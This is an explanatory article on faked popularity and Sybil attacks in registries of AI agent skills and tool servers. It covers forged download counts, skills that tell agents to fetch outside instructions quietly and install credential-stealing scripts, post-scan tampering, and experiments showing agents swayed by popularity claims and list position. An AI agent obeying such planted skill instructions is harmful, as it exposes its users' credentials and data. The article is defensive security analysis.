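# Sybil resistance in registries that rank agent tools and skills by popularity

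## How do agent skill registries work, and what is a Sybil attack?

An agent skill registry is a public catalogue from which people and their AI agents install add-ons. An AI agent is a language model running inside a program, called its host, that lets the model take actions such as editing files, running commands and browsing the web. The add-ons supply abilities that the model lacks or would otherwise have to work out each time, such as how to fill in a certain tax form or query a certain database. The larger registries hold tens of thousands of add-ons, and many display popularity signals or rank by them to help visitors choose. A popularity signal is any count or score that people take as a sign of use or approval, such as downloads, installs, stars or ratings.

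People can manipulate these signals. In a Sybil attack, someone gains influence by controlling many identities that pass for separate participants. (The name comes from *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities.) Allowing one star per account relies on the rough assumption that each account belongs to a different person. An attacker who opens five hundred accounts can give a malicious listing five hundred stars, which can raise it to where people and agents look. Sybil resistance is how well a system prevents extra identities from adding influence.

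### Skills, plugins and tool servers

A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, which sets out the common format, a skill is a folder containing at least a SKILL.md file, which has a short block of metadata followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. As Saha, Faghih and Feizi explain in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), an agent at first sees little more than each skill's name and description, and it loads the rest only when a task seems to call for it. So the description is documentation for people, and agents also use it to choose a skill.

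A plugin is a packaged extension of the host program, usually with code of its own. A tool server is a separate program that offers an agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. For example, one server lets an agent work on a track in a music editor. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's developer kits in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, though downloads are a poor measure of the number of users. The distinction between skills and tool servers is also becoming less clear, as the MCP project began a beta of "Skills over MCP" in October.

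How much harm an installed skill can do depends on the host. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, distinguish between what a skill's text declares, what the host's policy permits, and what happens when the agent runs. The same SKILL.md may be harmless on a host that forbids shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and dangerous on one that allows them. Xiong and Zhang ran hand-written pattern rules over the text of 64,324 readable skills from one registry. They found signs of at least one privileged capability in 85.06% of them, with shell commands in 58.08% and network access in 57.06%. These counts are generous because a web address in the text can be enough to trigger a match, and a match doesn't show that anything ran.

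*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills, distinguishes attacks through bundled scripts, which may for example harvest passwords, from attacks through the instructions themselves, which direct the agent to do the harm. Ordinary software packages can also contain malicious scripts. Attacks through instructions are a newer problem, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Vercel, a cloud company that runs a large skill directory, writes in *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*, "Skills are prompt injections by design." A prompt injection is text that enters a model's input and steers its behaviour. The term usually refers to an attack, but Vercel uses it to describe how skills normally work.

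### From publication to installation

ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, works in the usual way. Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough to pass a check can publish by uploading a folder, according to OpenClaw's overview page, *ClawHub*. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* explains that each upload creates a permanent version record, and automated checks can keep a release from public view. The listing page shows the owner, files, version history and scan status, as well as download, install and star counts.

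To answer a search, a registry typically converts the query and each skill's text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. It then returns the closest matches, perhaps with some adjustment for popularity. A person can compare a few listing pages before choosing a skill, but an agent may search, choose and install one on its own. The *ClawHub* skill listed on skills.sh includes instructions for an agent to use the registry whenever its user asks to find or install a skill. Its sample search command requests five results, so an agent that copies the command as written won't see the sixth-ranked skill.

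Installation copies the skill to the user's machine. OpenClaw records where the skill came from, so that a later update command can fetch the publisher's newer version from the same listing. A single command updates every installed skill. A listing keeps its download count when the publisher releases a new version, so almost all of the downloads in its current total may be of earlier versions with different contents.

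### What the main registries count

ClawHub gives popularity different weight in search, browsing, and trending lists. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, search currently ranks skills mainly by similarity of meaning, with a boost for exact name matches and a small boost for popularity that grows with the logarithm of engagement up to a cap. Visitors who browse skills without a query can sort by downloads, by stars, by a "recommended" order that mixes engagement with recency, or by a "trending" order based on installs over the past seven days. The API lists the most recently updated skills first by default. Plugins have a separate trending list, which ranks them by downloads plus three times net installs over the latest 24 hours.

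ClawHub counts downloads and installs separately. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, the install count goes up once for each logged-in user whose command-line tool reports installing the skill. It doesn't change if the same user installs the skill again or uninstalls it. Users who are not logged in or have turned reporting off are not counted.

skills.sh, Vercel's directory of agent skills, ranks them only by popularity. A skill in a public GitHub repository appears there once people install it with the skills command-line tool. Publishers don't submit skills to the site. According to its About page, the ranking uses anonymous install counts, with duplicates removed every hour. Each skill page shows the install count, the source repository, the agents that use the skill most and the results of security audits. The site's *API Reference* lists all-time, trending and hot views of the leaderboard.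 The hot view compares the past hour with the same hour the day before, so a burst of fake installs too small to change the all-time list could presumably have more effect there.

According to its data collection page, skills.sh removes duplicates every hour and then discards the fingerprint it used to spot them. Based on that description, the counting step doesn't stop the same machine from adding to the total again an hour later, though Vercel separately looks for suspicious patterns in the install data.

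The official MCP Registry, by contrast, does not use popularity to rank its entries. It holds descriptions of tool servers and records where their code is hosted. Model Context Protocol (2025), the launch announcement, presents it as a common source on which other marketplaces can build. The protocol's documentation calls the registry's data "deliberately unopinionated", with community ratings left to those marketplaces. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server*, the documentation for one such downstream catalogue, mentions that these catalogues may add ratings and usage statistics.

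Marketplaces that want usage figures for tool servers therefore have to get them elsewhere. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* takes the software package named in each listing and looks up its downloads on npm or PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python code. In early December 2026 it had counts for 24,806 of 78,140 listings, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of all the installs it could measure. Any weakness in how the package registries count downloads also affects these figures.

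Saha and colleagues put ClawHub at 64,000 skills in May 2026, skills.sh at 91,000 and another directory, LobeHub, at 288,000. Many skills are probably included in more than one of these totals, because registries often build their lists by crawling the same public repositories.

### What a download is worth

Saha and colleagues, who tested whether changes in wording could lift a skill in the rankings, give a formula for a ClawHub-style search score:

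score = lexical match + vector match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The lexical match measures how much of the query's wording appears in the listing, and the vector match measures how close the two are in meaning. The printed formula doesn't give the base of the logarithm. The popularity values below assume natural logarithms, which the "log" function computes in most programming languages.

| Downloads | Added to the score |
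| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 579 | 0.51 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.11 |

The figure of 579 is the average that Saha and colleagues estimated from 3,000 randomly chosen ClawHub skills. To gain a further 0.1, a skill must multiply its downloads by e^(0.1/0.08), or about 3.5. (With base-10 logarithms every entry would shrink by a factor of 2.3, and each further 0.1 would take about 18 times as many downloads.)

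Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness between two embeddings, cannot exceed 1, so half a point for popularity is a lot if the vector match uses that scale.

The logarithm makes it harder to dominate a search by downloads alone, but it also means that the first few hundred downloads raise a skill's score far more per download than later ones. Xiong and Zhang found a median of 515 downloads per listing on ClawHub in June 2026, and their totals imply an average of about 20,400 for the top 1% of listings. Faking enough downloads to take a new skill from zero to the median adds 0.50 to its score. Reaching the top 1% average takes nearly 20,000 more downloads and adds only another 0.29. ClawHub's present cap limits how much very large counts can add, but unless it is quite low, it doesn't reduce the gains from the first few hundred downloads.

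### Three ways to fake popularity

An attacker who wants those gains can forge the count. If a counter goes up with every request for a file, a script can raise it by repeating the request, without an account. OpenClaw's published traffic limits allow 1,200 download requests a minute from a single anonymous internet address, though the counter may well accept far fewer. Vercel saw people trying to inflate install counts on skills.sh within days of its launch. The natural defence is to exclude repeats and automated traffic from the count.

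In a true Sybil attack, one person votes through many accounts, and better counting does little to stop it. ClawHub's install counter ignores repeat installs by the same user, so the attacker uses another account. Each vote looks valid by itself, but the votes are fraudulent because one person cast them all. The price of an account limits the attacker, as does any method of detecting that the accounts are linked.

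Attackers can exploit trust that somebody else earned, without faking any votes, by copying a well-known skill, using a name that looks official or taking over a publisher's account. Underhill's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (2026) reported a case in which someone claimed a publisher prefix that visitors would associate with another party. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* described malicious copies of popular skills for Anthropic's coding agent, one of which was still on skills.sh after passing three security scans. Attackers can also build a reputation first and add malicious code later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that the security firm Zenity Labs had found cloned skills to which attackers later added credential-stealing code. An honest popularity count would not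 have caught any of these attacks. The relevant protections are proof of the publisher's identity and control over updates.

The methods combine easily, of course. A copied skill with a forged download count is more convincing than one with either alone.

Honest users could outweigh fake accounts if enough of them voted, but on ClawHub most don't. Xiong and Zhang crawled the entire registry on 22 June 2026 and counted 65,175 listings, of which 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. Only 1.72% had a comment. In a list sorted by stars, one fake star would therefore put a skill ahead of more than three quarters of the registry. Downloads are more plentiful but very uneven, with the top tenth of listings receiving 46.93% of them and the bottom half 18.79%.

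Part of the reason is that the registry was so new. It had nearly doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 listings, and most of the listings visible in June dated from March and April. Many skills were still in a cold start, meaning they had no history by which anyone could judge them. People may still have examined these skills, since they can read a file without leaving a star. The download figures come from ClawHub's own counters, so they include any downloads faked by June.

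## How has popularity been faked in skill registries?

For part of early 2026, anyone with a short script could raise a skill's download count on ClawHub as far as they liked. Researchers did so twice, in January and in March. Another team forged install counts on a different marketplace, and a fourth got a test skill into a well-known GitHub repository, which let the skill borrow the repository's stars. In all four cases, real users' agents ran the skill. The payloads did no damage, though three of the teams collected details such as user names or email addresses. (The security firms in this section sell security products or services, so they gain when the danger looks large.)

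### A count of 4,000 in an hour

Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security company Dvuln, ran the January test. ClawHub was then called ClawdHub, and it served the agent Clawdbot, which was later renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw. O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", advertised as helping people make decisions like Elon Musk. He told The Stack that the registry did not limit the rate of download requests or check whether they came from the same person. His script requested the file repeatedly until the download count passed 4,000. This took no more than an hour, according to MITRE (2026), a research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems.

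The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before O'Reilly stopped the test. Accounts usually say that 16 developers installed it in eight hours, or about one for every 250 false downloads, which cost almost nothing. Anyone who ran the skill saw a message saying that they had been harmlessly hacked, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. A criminal could have taken passwords from all 16 developers.

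It is unclear how many people the fake count persuaded, because O'Reilly had no second skill with an honest count for comparison, and the skill's name probably attracted people too. The listing now holds a harmless demonstration, *What Would Elon Do?*, in which O'Reilly, writing as orlyjamie (2026), names the catchy title as one of the things that brought readers there.

A registry might have spotted the problem by comparing its own download and install counts. SecureClaw's *What would Elon do*, an entry in an independent catalogue, later listed 4,501 downloads and 3 installs for the skill. The install figure is surely too low, since ClawHub's install counter misses some users. Crawlers also download skills without installing them, so listings without faked downloads will show a gap too. Still, it would be reasonable to investigate a skill with about 1,500 downloads per install.

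O'Reilly told 404 Media that Peter Steinberger, who created the agent, started pushing fixes immediately. O'Reilly said he had submitted some himself. By March, ClawHub's normal download route limited request rates and ignored repeat downloads of the same skill from one IP address or user within an hour.

### A second route to the same counter

These checks protected only the normal route. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that the company's researchers read ClawHub's public source code and found a function that added to the download count without any checks. ClawHub's developers had apparently meant only their own server to call it, but they had marked it as public, which in their software framework allowed anyone on the internet to call it directly.

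Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. The skill contained a function, presented as ordinary usage reporting, that sent the user's name and the machine's network name to Silverfort. Silverfort's researchers then faked more than 20,000 downloads. Within minutes the skill was first in the search results for its category, and over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies.

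The number of victims is unknown because each person who installed the skill could have run it many times. One person who used it ten times a day would account for sixty of the 3,900 executions. Silverfort collected user names and could presumably have counted distinct machines, but it published only the number of executions. This also makes the January and March results hard to compare, because a skill that handles email will run far more often than one that imitates Elon Musk, even if the same number of people install each.

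Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent searched ClawHub and picked Silverfort's skill, explaining that it had the highest score. Downloads counted towards that score. Under the formula that Saha and colleagues later published, 20,000 downloads would give a skill a lead of 0.28 over a competitor with the average of 579. A lead that large could easily decide between two skills whose descriptions fit the request about equally well.

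One choice by one agent is weak evidence. A language model's explanation of its choice may not give the real cause, and Silverfort doesn't report repeating the test without the false downloads. Only an experiment that changes the download count but keeps the text the same can measure the count's effect.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's team fixed it in under 24 hours. The fix stopped new forgeries that relied on the flaw, but would not by itself have corrected any totals that other people had already inflated.

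### Forged installs and a badly timed scan

Orca Security found a similar weakness in a prominent skill marketplace, which it doesn't name. The marketplace took its install counts from automatic usage reports. Anyone could send a report without logging in or installing anything, and every report added to the count. The description fits skills.sh, which counts installs the same way, lists skills hosted on GitHub, and shows audits from several scanners. If the marketplace was skills.sh, either its hourly removal of duplicates came later or Orca found a way past it.

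Orca used the forged counts alongside a gap in the marketplace's security checks. The marketplace scanned a skill when it first appeared and again only when its installs passed a threshold. Orca submitted a harmless skill, waited for the first scan to finish, and then added malicious instructions to the file on GitHub. It then forged several thousand installs, which made the skill look popular on the marketplace's homepage. Users who installed it received the altered file, while the listing still displayed the clean result from the first scan.

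The skill was eventually flagged, and the forged installs may have contributed, because enough of them would trigger the second scan. An attacker on this marketplace would have had to weigh the benefit of a higher rank against the risk of triggering that scan sooner. But a second scan at a fixed threshold is weak protection, because an attacker can also change the file afterward.

In another of Orca's tests, a listed skill contained instructions for the agent to install a second, malicious skill with usage reporting switched off. The marketplace's tool replaced any installed skill of the same name without warning, so the second skill overwrote a widely used one from the marketplace's own operator. The install data contained no record of the malicious skill. Install counts can therefore be too low for dangerous skills, as well as too high for skills that attackers promote.

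Orca also tried a slower method, where an attacker publishes a useful skill, inflates its installs to attract users, and changes it days or weeks later. The marketplace's update command refreshed every installed skill at once and offered no way to review the changes. In all three tests, Orca logged machines that ran its code, but it does not say how many or report a fix. It recommends that marketplaces accept an install report only with a signed token tied to a real installation.

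### Stars that belonged to somebody else

The security firm AIR made a skill look popular without forging a count. Its report of 22 June 2026, "The Story of Skills", describes a skill named brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, according to The Hacker News, and the skill then appeared under the repository's star count. Even if every star came from a real person who liked the collection, none would have been a judgement on AIR's skill.

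AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill included an instruction for agents to follow the setup steps on an outside website that AIR controlled, which at first led to Google's real documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to include instructions to download and run a script that sent AIR the user's email address. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts.

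Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, confirmed parts of this by tracing the submission, its review and the skill file on GitHub. The file was still in the repository on 23 September. Its instructions tell the agent to treat the outside documentation as the "ground truth" and to handle the installation without bothering the user. So the skill's text, its acceptance into a popular collection and its link to a domain that Google doesn't own are on public record. AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000, the corporate accounts and the claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. The Hacker News points out that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace.

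Even if the figure of 26,000 is right, the stars may have contributed little to it. People who came from the advertisement had already found the skill, so the stars could at most have reassured them. AIR didn't report how many users came from the advertisement and how many came from elsewhere.

In a later study, AIR took control of agents without using stars or advertising. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, written by one of AIR's investors, reports that 925 live skills were fetching instructions or software from dead links. AIR registered the abandoned addresses and gained control of about 134,000 agents that had installed those skills. The 134,000 figure also comes from AIR.

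A catalogue can also unintentionally inflate a skill's star count by showing the stars of the collection that contains it. ClawKit, another independent catalogue, shows 1,287 stars for orlyjamie's demonstration skill, while SecureClaw shows 11. ClawKit is probably displaying the stars of a GitHub repository that stores many publishers' skills. It also labels the listing "Official Verified".

### What better counting would change

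O'Reilly, Silverfort and Orca each found a counter that accepted repeated requests from the same sender, so they could inflate it without false accounts. The obvious fixes are to check the sender's identity on every route to the counter and to count each person only once. Any registry that ranks by popularity needs both, because otherwise anyone can forge a count for free.

If ClawHub's March rule had covered every route, each internet address could have added only one download per skill per hour. An attacker with one address would have needed 20,000 hours, or more than two years, to match Silverfort's 20,000 false downloads, but with a thousand addresses it would have taken 20 hours. Services rent out internet addresses in bulk, so such a rule slows attackers but doesn't stop a determined one.

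Counting each logged-in user once, as ClawHub already does for installs, would force the attacker into a true Sybil attack. Orca's signed tokens wouldn't prevent one, because someone who sets up 500 accounts and actually installs the skill from each will produce 500 valid tokens.

The four demonstrations can't show how well a registry would withstand that attack, because none of the researchers needed to try it. Criminals also have no reason to buy accounts while they can forge a counter. A lack of known Sybil campaigns from those months is therefore weak evidence that accounts are hard to get.

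### What criminals did

The criminal campaigns of 2026 seem to have relied much less on faked rank than the researchers did. The largest early one on ClawHub was ClawHavoc, named by the security firm Koi. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the registry, which found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from this campaign. A typical one looked professional but told the user to first install a "prerequisite", which was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The number of malicious skills grew so quickly that OpenSourceMalware had to update its *ClawdBot Skills Ganked Your Crypto* (2026) on 2 and 3 February.

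Koi describes a campaign that relied on large numbers of listings and familiar names, but doesn't mention any forged counts. Koi counted 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool, including misspellings such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub". Its list also includes 29 skills named "youtube-summarize" followed by five random characters, and similar batches for cryptocurrency wallets, stock prices and Google's office tools.

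Flooding a registry with near-identical listings can get a malicious skill in front of users without any fake downloads. Since ClawHub's search depends mainly on text, 29 near-identical listings for YouTube summaries could take all five places when an agent uses the sample search command. One party's listings would then look like a choice among many publishers, which is close to a Sybil attack that uses listings instead of voters. Rules about who may vote don't help, so a registry would have to either limit how many listings a new publisher can add or group near-copies in its results.

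By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Their number had more than doubled, but their share of the registry had fallen from about 12% to 8%. Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team, counted 1,184, according to SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills*. The academic study *ClawdPwned* identified 49 likely malicious skills. One of these helped users manipulate Reddit votes through multiple accounts and avoid detection, so at least one ClawHub publisher was offering a tool for Sybil attacks on another site.

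One suggestive sign of faked rank from this period is a "Twitter" skill on ClawHub that led to password-stealing malware. Meller (2026), in *From magic to malware*, reported on 2 February that it was the registry's most downloaded skill. Forged downloads may have put it in first place, since O'Reilly had shown a week earlier how little effort forging them took. It may also have risen honestly, because people wanted a Twitter skill and the registry was small. Meller doesn't say how it rose, and the public evidence doesn't settle it.

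Fake downloads also make it hard to estimate how many people a malicious skill has harmed. In *Anatomy of a Deception*, Cohen (2026) found a malicious skill called omnicogg that had collected more than 5,000 downloads in 19 days. That was on 6 March, ten days before Silverfort reported the counter's flaw. Because the researchers were able to forge downloads on the same counter, omnicogg's total may have come from thousands of victims or from a script that the attacker ran for a few minutes.

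Some attackers copied skills that were already popular. Pluto Security's *Clawing Out* reports that, in a wave related to ClawHavoc, attackers reproduced a legitimate skill's description and added instructions to install something harmful. A copied description matches a query as well as the original does, so an honest download count is one of the few things that can rank the original above the copy. A registry that dropped popularity from its ranking in response to forged counts would therefore help copyists.

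Steinberger quickly removed the copies that Pluto Security found and banned their publishers. ClawHub then added two automated scanners that could block downloads of flagged skills. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that had not been blocked. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Bans do little to stop publishers if they can easily open new accounts.

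TrojanPony, the campaign behind the fake Claude Code skills on skills.sh, began in July, also with copies. Zahn notes that the copies work like the originals apart from the Windows trojan inside. User feedback is therefore less useful, because people who are happy with a skill may honestly recommend it while the trojan runs.

In November the operators used bots to fake popularity. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), which summarises a report by AIR, describes desktop AI apps that bots had boosted and a fake PC version of the game GTA VI that 50 bots had forked. (Forking a repository makes one's own copy of it on GitHub, which displays the number of forks as a sign of interest.) These fake accounts promoted apps and a game, and ThreatRoundup doesn't report that bots raised any of the skills in a registry's rankings.

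Forks also kept the malware available. GitHub no longer hosts the account that first published the fake skills, but AIR counted 413 forks among the 487 public repositories that still carried the malware on 26 November. The operators had also used a stolen access token to add the malware to 20 of a legitimate developer's repositories, one of which had 3,300 stars.

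## Do people and agents install what looks popular?

O'Reilly and Silverfort both got real users' agents to run skills with inflated download counts, but neither test could show how many of those users the counts had persuaded. A false count may make people trust a skill more, or it may move the skill up the registry's list, where more people and agents come across it. Experiments with people suggest that the higher position helps an attacker more dependably. Position also influences language models, as do claims of popularity that anyone can write into a description.

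### Extra stars and downloads for Python packages

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, came close to testing the number by itself. They ran two field experiments on PyPI packages in 2023. For the first, they took 622 packages that had appeared in the last week of April and had public GitHub repositories, and randomly chose 100 to receive extra stars. They asked people they knew to star all 100, and also bought 50 stars from an online shop for each of 25 of those packages. By 21 May, the median package starred only by acquaintances had 19 more stars than the median untreated package, and the median package that also had bought stars had 69 more.

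The stars had no detectable effect on downloads three months later, or at any of Shen and Sood's other checks, the first of which came after one month. The stars also brought no detectable increase in forks, code contributions or bug reports.

In a second, much larger experiment, Shen and Sood randomly picked 4,814 of 23,916 packages with at least five downloads each. A script downloaded each selected package 100 times over six days in June, raising the median count from about 20 to about 100. After three months, they again found no detectable effect on later downloads. If anything, the treated packages grew very slightly more slowly than the others after the scripted downloads.

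These are the best experiments on fake popularity in software, but they rule out less than they might seem to. Shen and Sood kept the boosts small for ethical reasons, since neither the packages' maintainers nor their users had agreed to take part. The extra stars weren't enough to put any package on GitHub's trending page, so the packages' positions stayed about the same. The experiment also used a single boost, whereas a commercial campaign can keep adding stars for months.

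Another weakness of the second experiment is that PyPI's package pages didn't show download counts in 2023. The false downloads went into a public log, which developers could query or see summarised on other sites, so most people who considered a treated package probably never saw the inflated number. GitHub displays stars prominently, so the first experiment is the better test of the effect of a visible number.

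Both experiments also had low statistical power. Downloads vary so much between packages that the second experiment could reliably detect an average effect only if it exceeded about 86,000 downloads per package, or 83% of the mean. Medians are steadier, but they barely move if the treatment helps only a few packages. (Shen and Sood also give a far tighter bound for the median, but they calculate it from a baseline of 23,900 downloads, which is hard to square with a starting median of about 20.)

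O'Reilly's test produced about one install for every 250 false downloads. At that rate, 100 false downloads would add 0.4 installs per package, too few for the mean or median to have revealed, while 20,000 would bring an attacker 80 installs. Shen and Sood similarly note that even one organisation adopting a malicious package may be serious, and that hardly any experiment could detect an effect that small.

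Shen and Sood suggest that developers pay little attention to popularity because a bad package causes them real trouble, and because they can check the documentation and change history instead. Developers may also know that people can buy stars. Shen and Sood cite an earlier field experiment that fits this explanation, in which false upvotes on a social news site raised later ratings for some topics but not for posts about IT. They acknowledge that the explanation applies poorly to an agent that picks and installs a package with little human oversight.

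### Songs, films and the top of the list

The classic evidence that displayed popularity steers choice comes from Music Lab, a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any of them free. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports two experiments there with 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. Because the songs and the kind of visitor were the same in every world, any differences in which songs succeeded had to come from chance and people following one another.

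In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order, so a high count did not bring a better position. Downloads were still more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who saw no counts, and the hits differed from world to world. In the second experiment, the songs appeared in one column with the most downloaded at the top, and the results were more unequal and less predictable than in the first. Quality still had some influence, as the songs that people liked best without seeing counts rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well.

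Position may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments. The layout changed too, and no group saw the songs in order of popularity without the counts. The sorted list may also have made people notice the counts more.

Salganik and Watts later tested false popularity in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants. They inverted the true ranking of songs so that the least popular appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs climbed back, so the inversion did not last for the whole market. This is only mildly reassuring for a skill registry, since an attacker doesn't need a permanent place at the top, and O'Reilly's skill reached its 16 users in eight hours.

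Music Lab's visitors lost nothing by downloading a bad song. In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) gave participants more reason to choose carefully. They brought 1,107 people, nearly all students, into a computer lab and gave each a budget of €1.98, enough to buy two of ten American hits from the 1960s that few of them knew. Participants spent an average of almost 17 minutes on the task. Star ratings, download counts and recommendations had practically no effect on which songs they bought, although people who saw these signals listened to more music. A song's position on the screen did affect purchases, as did a scrolling list that showed only three songs at a time.

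The ratings and counts in this experiment reflected what an earlier group had actually bought, so it tested whether real popularity leads to more popularity. A false count might have had a larger or smaller effect. Position swayed the participants even though they had time to listen to every song, and nobody can examine 65,000 skills that way.

*Culling the Herd* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues, 2016) reports the closest thing to a test of rank in a real shop. A telecommunications company added a menu of popular films to its video-on-demand service. For 24 weeks it randomly changed the order of the films and the number of "likes" beside them, while 22,043 users rented films from the menu at prices from $1.30 to $5.20. Moving a film up one place raised its weekly sales by 4% on average. The order and the likes changed together, so the 4% is the effect of both.

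Films also lost their false ranks fairly quickly, because a film the company had promoted sold 15.9% less and collected 33.1% fewer likes than one that had earned the same place. The effect of each place was 84% smaller for the best-known quarter of films than for the rest. People often know something about a film before they rent it, but a new skill has no reputation outside the registry, so a false rank might well last longer there. Correction also depends on users noticing a problem, and they have little reason to suspect working copies like those in the TrojanPony campaign.

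Observational evidence suggests that rank affects which software people choose. *Informational cascades and software adoption on the Internet* reports that users' choices jumped and dropped with changes in download ranking. (An informational cascade happens when people copy earlier choices instead of relying on what they know themselves.) However, the rankings were not randomised, so whatever moved a program up the list may also have made more people want it.

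### Popularity claims in a tool's description

An attacker may not need to forge a count to make a tool or skill look popular to an agent. The publisher writes the description and can claim any number of users in it, and the agent often has no way to check the claim.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well such claims work. They offered a model two copies of the same tool, one with a sentence about popularity added to its description. They ran every test in both orders, 516 cases in all. The table shows, for each model, the ratio of correct uses of the copy with the claim to correct uses of the plain copy.

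| Claim in the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 users | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| 10 million users | 1.27 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 GitHub stars | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 GitHub stars | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 GitHub stars | 1.16 | 0.99 |

GPT-4.1 was modestly more likely to choose tools advertised as popular, but Qwen2.5-7B was not. A claim of ten million users had no more effect on GPT-4.1 than a claim of ten thousand, so the model seems to have responded to the presence of a claim rather than the number in it. In a registry's ranking formula, by contrast, every extra download raises a tool's score, at least until it reaches a cap.

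Some models are more easily swayed by claims of popularity. In a later comparison by Faghih and colleagues, o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, used the copy claiming 100,000 users in 58.8% of cases and the plain copy in 27.3%. This is only one model, but the result gives no reason to think that reasoning makes a model less susceptible to such claims.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested vague praise, without numbers, on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Calling a tool popular among developers raised the share of trials in which the model picked it by 18 percentage points for nano and 16 for mini. Adding superlatives, endorsements and promises of delighted users brought the increase to about 43 points for both.

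Wang had set aside three kinds of task until the analysis was fixed. On these, the combined praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, but no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect. This test could reliably detect such effects only if they were 16 points or more, so it might easily have missed one the size of the original popularity effect. Wang also calls the main results provisional, because independent raters had not finished checking that the praise contained no factual claims. In an earlier exploratory study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly reacted to popularity wording.

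Neither of the two OpenAI models ever chose a tool that didn't cover the country or language the task required, even when the tool was praised. They did worse with numerical limits. With the combined praise, nano chose a tool whose limit was too small 51% of the time, up from 16%. One such tool accepted 5 MB files when the user had a 300 MB file. An attacker can avoid being rejected for a missing capability by copying a useful skill, since the copy can do everything the original does.

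Saha and colleagues took 100 real skills from ClawHub and made copies that differed only by one added sentence in the description. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that it was well maintained or secure. Agents then chose between the original and the copy. Over 2,000 trials with each of four models, they chose the copy 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

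That figure shows how much agents trust descriptions in general. It isn't direct evidence about popularity, because the four kinds of claim didn't include download counts or stars. It does suggest that once a malicious skill is on an agent's shortlist, one sentence of self-promotion may raise its chance of being chosen more than a large count would. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough.

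### How position affects an agent

Models often favour one position in a list even when they have no reason to. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two tools with identical descriptions, it correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second. In Wang's tests, the first of two identical tools led by about 72 points with both OpenAI models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead picked the second tool 79% of the time.

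Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, studied seven models choosing among five tools that could all do the job. They rotated the list so that each tool appeared in each position equally often, and measured how far the choices departed from an even spread across positions:

position bias = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − 1/5|

Here pᵢ is the share of choices that went to position i, and the sum runs over all five positions. A model that spread its choices evenly would score 0, and one that always took the first tool would score 0.8. The scores, averaged over ten kinds of task, ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

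Position mattered most when the model did not strongly favour any one tool. When it did, the best predictor of which tool it favoured was how closely the tool's description matched the request. In Wang's results, nano's preference for one position also disappeared when only one tool covered the country or language in the request. So position often works as a tie-breaker, and a copied skill is likely to tie with the original.

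All of this concerns the order of tools that the agent can already see. The registry's search determines which tools the agent sees, and a tool left out of the results is at a much greater disadvantage than one listed second.

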